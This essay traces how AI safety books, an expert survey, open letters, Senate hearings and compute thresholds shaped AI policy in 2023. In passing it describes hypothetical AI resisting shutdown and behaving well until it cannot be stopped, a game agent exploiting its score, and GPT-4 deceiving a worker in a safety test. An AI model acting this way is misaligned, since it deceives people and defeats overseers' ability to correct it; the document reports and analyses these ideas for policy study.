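In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that intelligence and goals are independent, so a machine could be extremely capable and still pursue something worthless. His best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He also argued that very different goals lead to the same sub-goals. Whether a machine's goal is to produce paperclips or mathematical proofs, it will usually produce more if it stays switched on, keeps its present goal and acquires more computing power. It would therefore have a reason to resist being turned off, even if nobody had designed it to value survival. Bostrom added that such a machine might behave well until people could no longer stop it, so good behaviour during testing would be weak evidence that it was safe.

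In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, linked the danger to the way engineers already build machines. In what he called the "standard model", people specify an objective and the machine finds a way to achieve it. But people cannot write down everything they care about, and a capable machine may sacrifice whatever they leave out. Russell proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want and try to learn it from how people behave. Such a machine has a reason to let someone switch it off, because the attempt is evidence that it was about to do something wrong.

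In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that AI will destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects within a century at one in ten. He gave engineered pandemics one in thirty and nuclear war one in a thousand. He has explained the figure for AI as roughly an even chance that machines will surpass people this century, multiplied by a one-in-five chance that people then lose control of their future. Both inputs are his own judgement. The estimate was still useful to journalists because it let readers compare AI with dangers they already knew about.

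Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) added examples from real systems. In one, a program trained to play a boat-racing game kept circling and hitting the same targets because this scored more points than finishing the race. In another, a model trained on hospital records predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true only because doctors gave them intensive care, so a hospital that relied on the model might have sent them home. Christian also discussed racial bias, and treated all of these as failures to make systems do what people intend. His approach could have united the researchers who quarrelled in 2023 over present and future harms.

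Two shorter works reached people who would not read a whole book. In January 2015 the blogger Tim Urban retold much of Bostrom's argument in two illustrated essays on his site, *Wait But Why*. In late 2021 Russell gave the Reith Lectures, the BBC's annual radio series.

These works explained the danger in far more detail than what governments should do about it. Ord's recommendations, for example, included exploring options for the international governance of advanced AI, which is too general to write into law.

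### Hogarth's essay in the Financial Times

The clearest borrowing from this material is in an essay that Ian Hogarth wrote for the Financial Times in April 2023. Hogarth was an investor in AI companies who took charge of the British government's taskforce two months later. A reader who reposted the essay said it was apparently the most-read story on the newspaper's website for a time.

Hogarth's *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023) takes its example of how AI could kill everyone from Russell's Reith Lectures, which Hogarth credits. The United Nations asks an AI system to make the oceans less acidic. Knowing that badly specified objectives are dangerous, the UN also requires that the by-products be non-toxic and harm no fish. The system invents a self-multiplying catalyst that meets every condition, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The example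 shows in a few sentences why adding conditions may not make an objective safe.

Hogarth names none of the four books. He ends by warning of an AI capable of "infinite self-improvement", which sounds like Bostrom, but he could have heard the idea from almost anyone he met in the industry. The mathematician I. J. Good had described it in 1965.

Most of the essay draws on other sources. Hogarth writes that his concern turned into "deep fear" after a dinner in February 2023, where a researcher told him that AI able to do any human task was possible "from now onwards". He took data on the growth of training compute from Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim and colleagues. He also used his own 2021 count of fewer than 100 people at the main laboratories working on alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals people intend. His newest evidence was a safety test in which GPT-4 posed as a person with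 poor eyesight to get a worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots.

Earlier work gave Hogarth his main illustration and some of his data, but he had other reasons to be afraid. He had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups, owned a small stake in Anthropic and knew many of the people building the most advanced systems. He would probably have written a similar essay without Russell's lecture, though he would have needed another way to explain how a well-meant instruction could kill everyone.

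### Hearings and official papers

*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records the Senate hearing of 16 May at which Altman, IBM's Christina Montgomery and the scientist Gary Marcus testified. Blumenthal quoted a line in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The line came from a 2015 blog post that also recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Blumenthal quoted it without Bostrom's argument and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, which were Blumenthal's own greatest worry.

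Russell made the argument to the same subcommittee in July. In Russell (2023), *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, he used the phrase "standard model" for machines that pursue objectives people give them. *Human Compatible* had used the phrase in the same sense, so it is reasonable to infer that the testimony drew on the book, although he did not cite it at that point.

Russell had to adapt his 2019 theory to fit ChatGPT, though he could do so quickly. A chatbot learns to imitate human writing rather than being given a single objective such as fixing the oceans. Russell suggested that it may pick up human goals along the way, because people write to persuade, sell or win affection. His example was a long conversation in which Microsoft's chatbot told a New York Times journalist to leave his wife. In oral evidence published by the UK Parliament, he also said that language models were a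 piece of the puzzle but "not on the direct path" to superintelligence.

Other speakers relied on different authorities. When the House of Lords (2023) debated advanced AI on 24 July, Lord Ravensdale described superintelligence in terms close to Bostrom's, but the thinkers he named were economists. He took the case for spending money on unlikely disasters from Martin Weitzman's work on climate change, and the phrase "radically uncertain world" from John Kay and Mervyn King. He used the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs to illustrate the loss of control. The AI safety books may have influenced him, but the speech gives little reason to assume they did.

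The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, named Bostrom and Yudkowsky in its *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), written for Schumer's December forum on "doomsday scenarios", but noted that critics had attacked their original scenarios. It cited a 2020 survey of experts, which said the informal alternatives had left it unclear which scenarios experts found most plausible. The think tank concluded that governments first needed to understand the threats better, which shows that existing literature can also supply reasons for delay.

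Official texts use terms familiar from earlier writing on AI safety without naming a source. The Bletchley Declaration refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Biden's order treats the ability to evade human control through deception as one sign of a dangerous model, which resembles Bostrom's warning about machines that behave well only while they are weak. Both links to the earlier writing are inferences. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had alignment teams by 2023, so officials could have learned the terms from companies.

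### The 2022 survey of AI researchers

Journalists could cite a survey more easily than a 300-page argument. AI Impacts, a research group whose fiscal sponsor was MIRI, first polled machine learning researchers in 2016. It repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 and published the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* less than four months before ChatGPT appeared. By late May 2023, the group had listed nine press articles and interviews from that year that cited it, five of them in the New York Times.

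The FTX Future Fund had promised up to $250,000 for this survey. AI Impacts had already published the results when FTX collapsed, and the fund did not pay as planned.

AI Impacts started with everyone who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. It randomly set some of them aside for a different survey and wrote to the roughly 4,271 others whose email addresses it could find. It received 738 replies, some incomplete, a response rate of 17%. According to its *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, AI Impacts usually offered payment to attract people with no special interest in the subject, including $50 for those in the final round.

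Three of the questions dealt with catastrophe:

- **Long-run outcome.** Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100% among five outcomes. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%. The mean was 14%, 48% of respondents gave at least 10%, and a quarter gave zero.
- **Extinction from AI.** A random subset estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median was 5%.
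- **Extinction from loss of control.** Another random subset estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same result. The median was 10%.

The last two medians are in an odd order. Extinction through loss of control is one form of extinction from AI, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. AI Impacts pointed out that different people had answered the two questions, so the gap could be due to chance. It also suggested that people may find a specific story more believable than a general one.

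In Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt found from the survey's raw data that 149 people had answered the general extinction question and 162 the one about losing control. She also quoted the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who had found that 81 of the 162, exactly half, put the probability at 10% or higher.

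### How the press changed the figure

Ezra Klein of the New York Times reported the result accurately in March 2023. In his column, which Friendly Letter's *Ezra Klein on AI* reproduces, he quoted the question about losing control word for word and gave the median answer of 10%, but he did not mention how few people had answered it.

Later that month, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin changed much more in the same newspaper. In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (2023), they asked readers to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, then wrote in TIME that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction.

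| | Who gave the answer | What they put at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| The survey | 81 of 162 conference authors | Extinction or similar disempowerment because people cannot control AI |
| Klein | "A.I. experts" (as a median) | The same |
| Harari and colleagues | Half of more than 700 "top academics and researchers" | Extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI systems |
| Tegmark | Half of AI researchers | Human extinction |

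Harari and colleagues combined the wording of one question with the result of another, since the general question about future AI had a median of 5%. They also described the respondents as the people behind the leading AI companies, but AI Impacts had selected them because they had published at conferences. The comparison with a plane added to the error, because engineers can inspect an aircraft they have built, whereas these researchers were making undated guesses about machines that did not exist.

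Some critics also overstated their case. Mathias Sundin, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, put the response rate for the question at 4%, which is roughly 162 out of 4,271. But AI Impacts had shown the question to only a random subset of the 738 respondents, so most of them had not refused to answer it. Katja Grace, who led the survey, explained this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She reported that in the larger 2023 survey, an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

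A random sample of 162 is small but still useful, since the true share would probably fall within about eight percentage points of one half. The more serious doubt is whether the 83% of researchers who never replied would have answered differently. Grace partly addressed this with data from 2023, when respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. The result was therefore probably not created by people with a strong prior interest in the danger. But it also means that many answers were guesses by people who had barely considered the question. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who regretted taking part in 2023, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey asked respondents to speculate about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

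An accurate headline would have been nearly as alarming, because 48% of the researchers who answered the question about long-run outcomes gave at least a 10% chance of something extremely bad, such as human extinction. The misreporting made the evidence look much stronger than it was, but many respondents did have this concern.

AI Impacts also asked respondents more directly about the books' arguments by showing them a summary by Russell of why a capable machine with a slightly wrong objective could be dangerous. About 58% considered this a very important problem or among the most important in the field. Only 27% thought it more valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI, and 40% thought it less valuable. Most researchers in 2022 apparently accepted that the problem was real but did not consider it urgent.

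The AI Impacts survey is the best example of earlier work that shaped what the public read in 2023, but it wasn't the only source of alarming numbers. On 10 April, Fortune's *A.I. could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'* (Bove, 2023) reported that a third of researchers feared such an outcome, based on a different survey in a Stanford report. Three years later, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gave estimates from individuals, with 10% to 20% from Hinton and up to 20% from Musk. Without the AI Impacts survey, journalists would probably have found another figure, though perhaps not one that so many of them could attribute to researchers in general.

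### Nine years with little effect on policy

*Superintelligence* had been in print for nearly nine years when Altman testified before the Senate, but governments had been slow to respond to such books. A 2016 White House report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, considered the possibility of superintelligent machines and concluded that it "should have little impact on current policy". On 29 June 2023, the MP who opened a House of Commons debate on AI found it extraordinary that the Commons had never held a general debate on the subject before (House of Commons, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

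There was at least one exception. Britain's *National AI Strategy* of September 2021 said that the government took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. The community's ideas had reached an official document more than a year before ChatGPT, which may help explain why Britain responded to the new interest with a taskforce and a summit. But the strategy led to no comparable action at the time.

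This long wait is consistent with the preparation claim, since Kingdon's theory predicts that ideas will sit unused until events create an opening. But it rules out the stronger view that the books would have brought about the policies of 2023 by themselves. The Press Herald, a Maine newspaper, noted in its report on the July hearing that futurists had warned of uncontrollable AI for years. In the six months before the hearing, prominent researchers had come to expect it sooner. Bengio told the senators that the leap to systems like ChatGPT had surprised him and that the "shorter timeline is more worrisome". He could have learned the reasons for worry from a book published in 2014, but not that the timeline was short.

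### Arguments learned from people

Many people who wrote and spoke about the danger in 2023 had learned about it in conversation. Klein had tried to spend time regularly with people working on AI since he moved to the San Francisco area in 2018. The book he quoted in his March column was Meghan O'Gieblyn's *God, Human, Animal, Machine*, which is not about AI safety. The source list for the *Ezra Klein Show* episode "Why A.I. Might Not Take Your Job or Supercharge the Economy" includes O'Gieblyn's book, the AI Impacts survey and a new paper by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, but none of the four books.

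Politicians also relied on experts directly, and committees could invite them to give evidence. In the House of Lords' *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), Lord Fairfax of Cameron thanked "a brilliant young AI researcher at Cambridge" who studied the technology's risks. Cherwell's *Oxford researchers warn about the dangers of AI* reports that Michael Osborne and Michael Cohen gave evidence to a Commons committee, which heard that AI could "kill everyone". Malo Bourgon of MIRI told Schumer's forum that the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment was human extinction, a claim the senators could understand without having read Bostrom.

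The books may still have mattered indirectly, by persuading the people whom journalists and politicians later consulted. Altman's recommendation of *Superintelligence* in 2015 is evidence of this, and the careers of many younger researchers may be too. But influence through years of reading and conversation is hard to trace, and supporters of the preparation claim could credit almost any remark about AI risk to it. Russell's case is easier to follow, since he wrote a book, gave the lecture that Hogarth used and then testified himself. But the Senate might have invited him for his textbook and 40 years of research even if he had never written *Human Compatible*.

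## The open letters and spokespeople of 2023

Two open letters did more than any book to put the dangers of advanced AI in the news in 2023. AI safety nonprofits organised both, and the first drew on experience and contacts that went back to 2015. But most of the scientists and executives who spoke about the danger that year had built their reputations outside AI safety.

### The 2015 letter and the Asilomar principles

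The Future of Life Institute was founded in 2014. In January 2015, after a conference in Puerto Rico, it published its first open letter on AI, which called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and for systems that do what people want. The mildly worded text mentioned the possible end of disease and poverty and came with a list of research questions. Musk, Stephen Hawking and Russell signed it, as did Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks.

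Two years later the institute invited researchers to Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had agreed limits on genetic engineering in 1975. The organisers kept only the principles that at least 90% of participants supported, which left 23. One principle was that advanced AI could be "a profound change in the history of life on Earth" and that people should plan for it with matching care.

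Six years later, the Future of Life Institute reused that sentence in the first paragraph of its pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), and complained that nobody was doing the planning. Few other documents from 2023 borrow so directly from earlier work.

By 2023 the institute therefore knew how to run an open letter and which eminent researchers might respond. But an earlier signature was a poor guide to whether someone would sign again. LeCun signed in 2015, but he did not sign the pause letter and was not among the initial signatories of the extinction statement.

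### How the institute produced the pause letter

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) names Bengio and Russell among the experts the staff consulted, along with the heads of several AI nonprofits. The other signatories learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign.

*Why They're Worried*, a student paper from MIT (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), reports that the institute personally approached hundreds of leading researchers and people in industry in the weeks before publication. The letter is dated 22 March and cites OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which came out on 14 March, so the institute was still writing it no more than eight days before the letter's date. An organisation with no contacts among AI researchers could hardly have gathered the signatures in time.

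Someone shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready to launch it, and pranksters added the names of people who had never signed. Newspapers reported on the letter about a week after the date on it. Struckman and Kupiec counted more than 50,000 signatures within two months, but the institute's page now shows 31,810, perhaps because the institute removed names it could not verify.

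The letter also drew on the AI safety literature. To support the letter's opening claim that AI can pose profound risks, the institute cited 12 works, including *Superintelligence*, *Human Compatible* and *The Alignment Problem*. These citations show a use of those books in the events of 2023 more clearly than the Senate transcripts do.

The same list includes *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others on the harms of large language models. Bender and Gebru are among the best-known critics of the AI safety community. Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that four experts were concerned about how the institute had used their work.

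### Why people signed

Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories of the letter to ask why they had signed it. They received 37 contributions, 21 of them in interviews. Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not expect the apocalyptic scenario described in parts of the text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong.

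People signed because they thought AI companies were moving too fast and wanted somebody to notice. Some hoped to give developers an excuse to slow down. Others were addressing governments, including the roboticist Alan Winfield, who said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. The signatories' worries included false information, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies.

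The paper was coursework that had not been peer-reviewed, and people who answer such emails may differ from those who ignore them. It is still the most direct evidence on what the signatures meant, because most respondents were among the first people the institute approached. Their answers suggest that the institute gave people with many separate worries one way to voice them publicly, not that a decade of AI safety work had convinced the signatories that extinction was likely.

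The institute's president, Max Tegmark, described a similar aim in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023). He said he had never expected an immediate pause. He wanted to make it respectable to ask whether AI development should slow down, because he thought many people were anxious but afraid of looking like "Luddite scaremongers".

### Who paid for the institute

Much of the press treated the letter as Elon Musk's. In its first story, which ThePrint carried, Reuters cited the European Union's register of lobbyists in naming the Musk Foundation as one of the institute's primary funders. Reuters later corrected another story to call the foundation a major donor rather than the primary one.

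Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, is the Future of Life Institute's largest donor "by far", according to the institute's *Finances*. He gave $665 million in cryptocurrency without conditions in 2021, and part of it serves as an endowment. Jaan Tallinn has sat on the board since the beginning, and the institute says he is the only donor with influence over its positions.

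Most accounts of the claim that field-building prepared the ground for 2023 centre on Open Philanthropy. But the letter that first brought the subject into the news came from an organisation that did not depend on Open Philanthropy and had enough money of its own to ignore any donor's advice.

### What officials did with the pause letter

No government ordered a pause. That week UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, called on governments to put a global framework on AI ethics into practice. The institute counted this as an effect of the letter, but UNESCO's member states had adopted the framework in 2021. So UNESCO officials were using the publicity to promote a solution they already had, much as Kingdon would have predicted.

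In April a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act asked for a world summit on AI. They shared some of the letter's concerns but distanced themselves from its more alarmist statements.

Tegmark gave the letter more credit than this. Looking back in September, he said it had "exploded into the public sphere" and that Senate hearings had followed. They had, but the Senate's homeland security committee had already held a hearing on the risks of AI, with Matheny as a witness, on 8 March, two weeks before the date on the letter. ChatGPT had been out for more than three months by then, and senators had their own reasons to take an interest. The letter probably made it easier for politicians to raise the more extreme dangers in public, which was Tegmark's stated aim, but it is hard to credit it with the hearings.

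### The extinction statement

The pause letter's main weakness was that it gave readers so much to disagree with. The Center for AI Safety avoided this by keeping its statement to a single sentence of 22 words. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, that the centre had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because that would have diluted the message. People who disagreed about both the nature of the danger and its remedy could therefore sign.

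The centre first sought signatures from a few prominent experts, including Hinton, who had left Google that month. The statement then reached the leading AI companies, where employees signed it. Understandably, few people at those companies had signed the pause letter, which called on them to stop work. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the day it appeared, less than ten weeks after the date on the pause letter.

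Open Philanthropy's part is much clearer here. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* dates the first grant, of $5.2 million, to November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released. The second grant, recorded in Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)*, came the month before the statement. The centre could spend both grants as it liked.

Open Philanthropy described the centre's work as technical research and field-building when it made the first grant in November. It added "advocacy" to the description of the second grant in April, which may be significant. The funder evidently knew about the change and paid for it, but it had given the original $5.2 million to an organisation it regarded as doing research. A one-sentence statement costs very little to produce. The money mattered because it paid for staff who had the time and standing to ask people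 to sign.

Officials responded faster than they had in March. Rishi Sunak wrote that his government was "looking very carefully" at the statement. When asked about it, the White House press secretary said the country had to reduce AI's risks before it could seize the opportunities. Sunak announced the summit eight days after the statement appeared.

The statement came too late to have started any of this, however. Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic the week before, Altman had already testified to the Senate, and Britain had announced its taskforce in April. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* itself presented the statement as an expression of "growing public sentiment" and cited a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. The statement added the companies' own signatures, and after 30 May it was much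 harder for an official to dismiss extinction as an outsider's concern.

### Who testified in the Senate

Four Senate hearings between May and September 2023 dealt mainly with governing advanced AI or with the threat new technology posed to national security. Blumenthal chaired the first three, in a subcommittee of the Judiciary Committee, and a homeland security subcommittee held the fourth.

The table sorts their 12 witnesses by the first of these rules that fits:

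- **AI safety organisation:** before 2023 the witness led or worked for an organisation that depended mainly on donations from AI safety funders.
- **Company:** the witness was an executive of a technology company.
- **Changed his mind:** the witness was an academic who had recently said in public that he had become much more worried.
- **Other:** none of these applies.

| Witness | Position | Hearing | Group |
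|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | 16 May | Company |
| Christina Montgomery | Chief privacy and trust officer, IBM | 16 May | Company |
| Gary Marcus | Emeritus professor, New York University | 16 May | Other |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | 25 July | Company |
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor, University of Montreal | 25 July | Changed his mind |
| Stuart Russell | Professor, Berkeley | 25 July | AI safety organisation |
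| Woodrow Hartzog | Law professor, Boston University | 12 September | Other |
| William Dally | Chief scientist, Nvidia | 12 September | Company |
| Brad Smith | President, Microsoft | 12 September | Company |
| Gregory Allen | Center for Strategic and International Studies | 19 September | Other |
| Jeff Alstott | Scientist, RAND | 19 September | Other |
| Dewey Murdick | Executive director, CSET | 19 September | AI safety organisation |

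Five of the 12 came from companies, two from AI safety organisations and four from elsewhere, and the remaining one was a recent convert. Altman's hearing, which drew the most attention, included nobody from an AI safety organisation.

The count of two may be too high. Russell counts because Open Philanthropy had paid for most of the research centre he founded at Berkeley in 2016, but he might have been invited to testify for his textbook alone. Of the 12 witnesses, only Murdick clearly owed his invitation to a post that AI safety donors had created.

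The number rises to at least six under a looser rule that counts every witness whose institution had taken any money from these donors before 2023, including investments. Altman's OpenAI had received $30 million in 2017. Anthropic had raised much of its early capital from Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. Bengio's institute in Montreal had accepted an Open Philanthropy grant for AI safety research, and RAND had taken the small 2020 grant.

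That rule would wrongly credit field-building with Altman's appearance, since the Senate invited him as the head of the company behind ChatGPT. But the stricter rule leaves out Amodei and Alstott. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Alstott had worked with Matheny in the White House, and *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* calls him a well-known effective altruist. Adding them to Russell and Murdick makes four of 12, which is probably the fairest figure for witnesses with substantial earlier ties to the community.

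The choice of hearings also raises the community's share. Other Senate committees held hearings in these months on patents, copyright and the government's own use of AI, and including those hearings would lower the share.

It took someone like Hinton to make news, but the community was better represented among the people journalists asked for comment. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which Tallinn had co-founded in 2012, lists its researchers' media appearances in *Response to Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh explained on BBC radio why he had signed the pause letter, and his colleagues Shahar Avin and John Burden discussed it on other programmes. Broadcasters could find experts at CSER at short notice because donors had been paying for such posts for a decade.

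### Who persuaded Hinton and Bengio

Defenders of field-building can reasonably reply that even if Hinton and Bengio owed their fame to neural networks, that doesn't explain why they used it to warn about extinction. Russell and others had been warning colleagues like them about AI risk for years, which could be why the two changed their minds in 2023.

In Bengio's case, the evidence is fairly strong. He signed the 2015 letter and the Asilomar principles, and in 2019 he endorsed Russell's book as "essential reading". That October, LeCun argued on Facebook that machines would have no drive to dominate people unless somebody built one in. Russell replied that a machine rewarded only for fetching coffee would have a reason to disable anyone who might switch it off. Bengio then asked LeCun how he would answer Russell. By the time Bengio helped with the pause letter, he had known Russell's argument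 for years and taken it seriously.

Hinton had also heard the argument early. In The New Yorker's November 2015 profile of Bostrom, Hinton told Bostrom that he did not expect machines to match people before 2070. He added that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. So he already accepted much of the case for concern when he signed the 2015 letter, but he did not think it was urgent.

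Hinton and Bengio both said their estimates of the time left before machines became smarter than people had changed by 2023. When Hinton left Google, he said he had once thought such machines were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. The new language models, rather than advocates, had led Bengio to shorten his estimate too.

Persuasion and surprise could therefore both have been necessary. Someone who already believes that machines more capable than people would be dangerous has an obvious reason to speak out on learning that they may arrive soon. Without that belief, the same person might have reacted to ChatGPT by worrying mainly about jobs. Earlier work most plausibly influenced the spokespeople in this way, and Bengio's record fits this explanation well.

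It fits Hinton's less well, because he had spent his life comparing brains with computers and could have reached the first belief on his own, without a funded institute. Tegmark himself pointed out Alan Turing's 1951 warning that people should expect to lose control to machines that outsmarted them.

LeCun's case also limits how much anyone can credit to persuasion. He had the same training as the other two, shared their prize, signed the same letter in 2015 and argued with Russell directly, but he judged the technology differently and Russell's arguments did not change his mind.

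Hendrycks offered another explanation, which requires fewer people to have changed their minds. He called the extinction statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such concerns only in private. He had an interest in describing it that way, but the AI Impacts survey of 2022 had also found such concern among ordinary researchers. If many signatories were already worried, the organisers did not have to persuade them in 2023, only to provide a sentence they could sign and enough prominent names that nobody had to go first. Both the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute were in a position to do that.

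## Where compute thresholds came from

Neither open letter gave officials a way to decide which models to regulate. The pause letter asked laboratories to stop work on systems more powerful than GPT-4, but nobody can measure how powerful a model is before it exists. The laws and orders that followed mostly used a compute threshold. People in and around the AI safety community had been writing about computing power for five years by then, so this is one of the better cases for the claim that field-building prepared the ground. But the earliest specific number for a threshold dates from April 2023, almost five months after ChatGPT's release.

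### Why regulators count operations

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) compares the compute used in training to the distance a car travels. A chip's performance, measured in operations per second, is more like the car's speed. Journalists sometimes confuse the two. The threshold in Biden's order was a total of 10^26 operations over the whole of training, but KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, an Associated Press report from 2024, gave it as 10^26 operations per second. Reaching that speed would take about 50 billion of Nvidia's H100 chips.

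Heim and Koessler (2024) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds* that this total suits regulators because developers can estimate it before training starts. A large training run can occupy tens of thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars, so companies plan it carefully. By contrast, a test for dangerous abilities can't be run until there is a model to test.

Outsiders can also check the figure. The largest runs need specialised chips, which are scarce and mostly sit in big data centres. A company that rents out these chips can see how much a customer used without looking at the customer's data or model.

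The most important reason is that training compute roughly tracks what a model can do. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training compute and the size of a model's errors. Models with smaller errors tend to have more abilities, some of them dangerous. Heim and Koessler admit that each of these relationships is imperfect, and they call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

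They therefore recommend using the threshold only as a first filter, to pick out a few models for closer study. Tests of those models then determine which safety measures the developer must take. Other regulators work in a similar way. The EU, for example, places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, although a smaller platform could do more harm. A compute threshold also spares universities and small companies, which can't afford to reach it.

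Heim and Koessler were at GovAI when they wrote their paper. Heim had also worked on the compute data that Hogarth used in his essay, and he was at RAND when he co-wrote the article with Pistillo. So much of the case for compute thresholds comes from a small group of people who know one another's work, and donors concerned about AI safety funded several of their employers.

### How to estimate training compute

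The usual estimate for a language model is

C = 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations needed to train on one token, per parameter. The model multiplies by the parameter and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Working backwards through the model to find out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. *AI and compute* (2018), an analysis from OpenAI, used the same count, with two operations for each pair of multiplication and addition, times three for the forward and backward passes.

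OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 operations.

If a company keeps N and D secret, outsiders can estimate compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the length of the run and the fraction of top speed achieved in practice, which OpenAI's analysis usually assumed was a third. Such estimates are rough, but a twofold error matters little when the thresholds are ten times apart.

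| Model or threshold | Operations | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10^23 | 0.3 times |
| GPT-3 | 3.15 × 10^23 | 1 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 32 times |
| GPT-4, according to Epoch's estimate | About 2 × 10^25 | 67 times |
| Biden's order, all other models | 10^26 | 317 times |

GPT-4 was thus already over the EU's threshold but would have needed about five times as much compute to reach the order's. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2024) estimated the cost of reaching each threshold, assuming that a developer rents H100 chips at $2 an hour and gets 40% of their full speed. Reaching 10^26 operations would take 34.7 million chip-hours, or about $69 million. Clark added 50% for bugs and failed runs, which brought the total to $104 million. Reaching the EU's threshold would cost a tenth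 of that, and he predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected.

The order's lower threshold applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. These models typically need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose ones, and officials feared that someone could use them to design a weapon. Heim and Koessler doubted that a compute threshold works well for such models. There is little research on scaling laws in biology, the quality of the data matters more, and many laboratories can afford a training run of that size.

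### From measuring compute to monitoring it

In March 2018 Tim Hwang, who had worked on AI policy at Google, published a paper on computational power and the social impact of AI. The paper drew attention to how hardware shapes who can build AI and how AI affects society, but did not propose a legal threshold.

OpenAI's analysis followed in May. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the compute behind well-known AI systems and found that the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. They wanted policymakers to increase funding for academic research and start addressing safety and misuse, but they did not recommend limiting compute or requiring anyone to report it. They contributed a way to measure AI progress with a single number. They thanked Clark and Katja Grace of AI Impacts, among others, for their help.

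Miles Brundage of OpenAI and dozens of co-authors went further in a 2020 report on how AI developers could back up their claims about safety. Among other things, they suggested that a laboratory measure the compute used in a single project in great detail, to see how well it could be done. This was meant to help verify developers' claims, but it was voluntary. The following year, Clark and Jess Whittlestone, a Cambridge researcher who later joined the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, proposed that governments track what AI systems could do and how they affected society. They didn't propose a compute threshold either.

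In 2022, Epoch's researchers began to publish more reliable data, which cover many more systems than OpenAI's did and show slower growth. Heim and Koessler use these data to report that training compute has doubled about every six months since 2010. The order's drafters needed figures like these because they couldn't sensibly set a threshold above existing models without knowing roughly how much compute those models used.

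The most detailed plan for enforcing a rule came out in March 2023. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, described how a government could check whether a company, or another country, had broken an agreement on training. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, borrowed from the inspection of nuclear sites. His system has three parts:

- Each specialised chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is helping to train.
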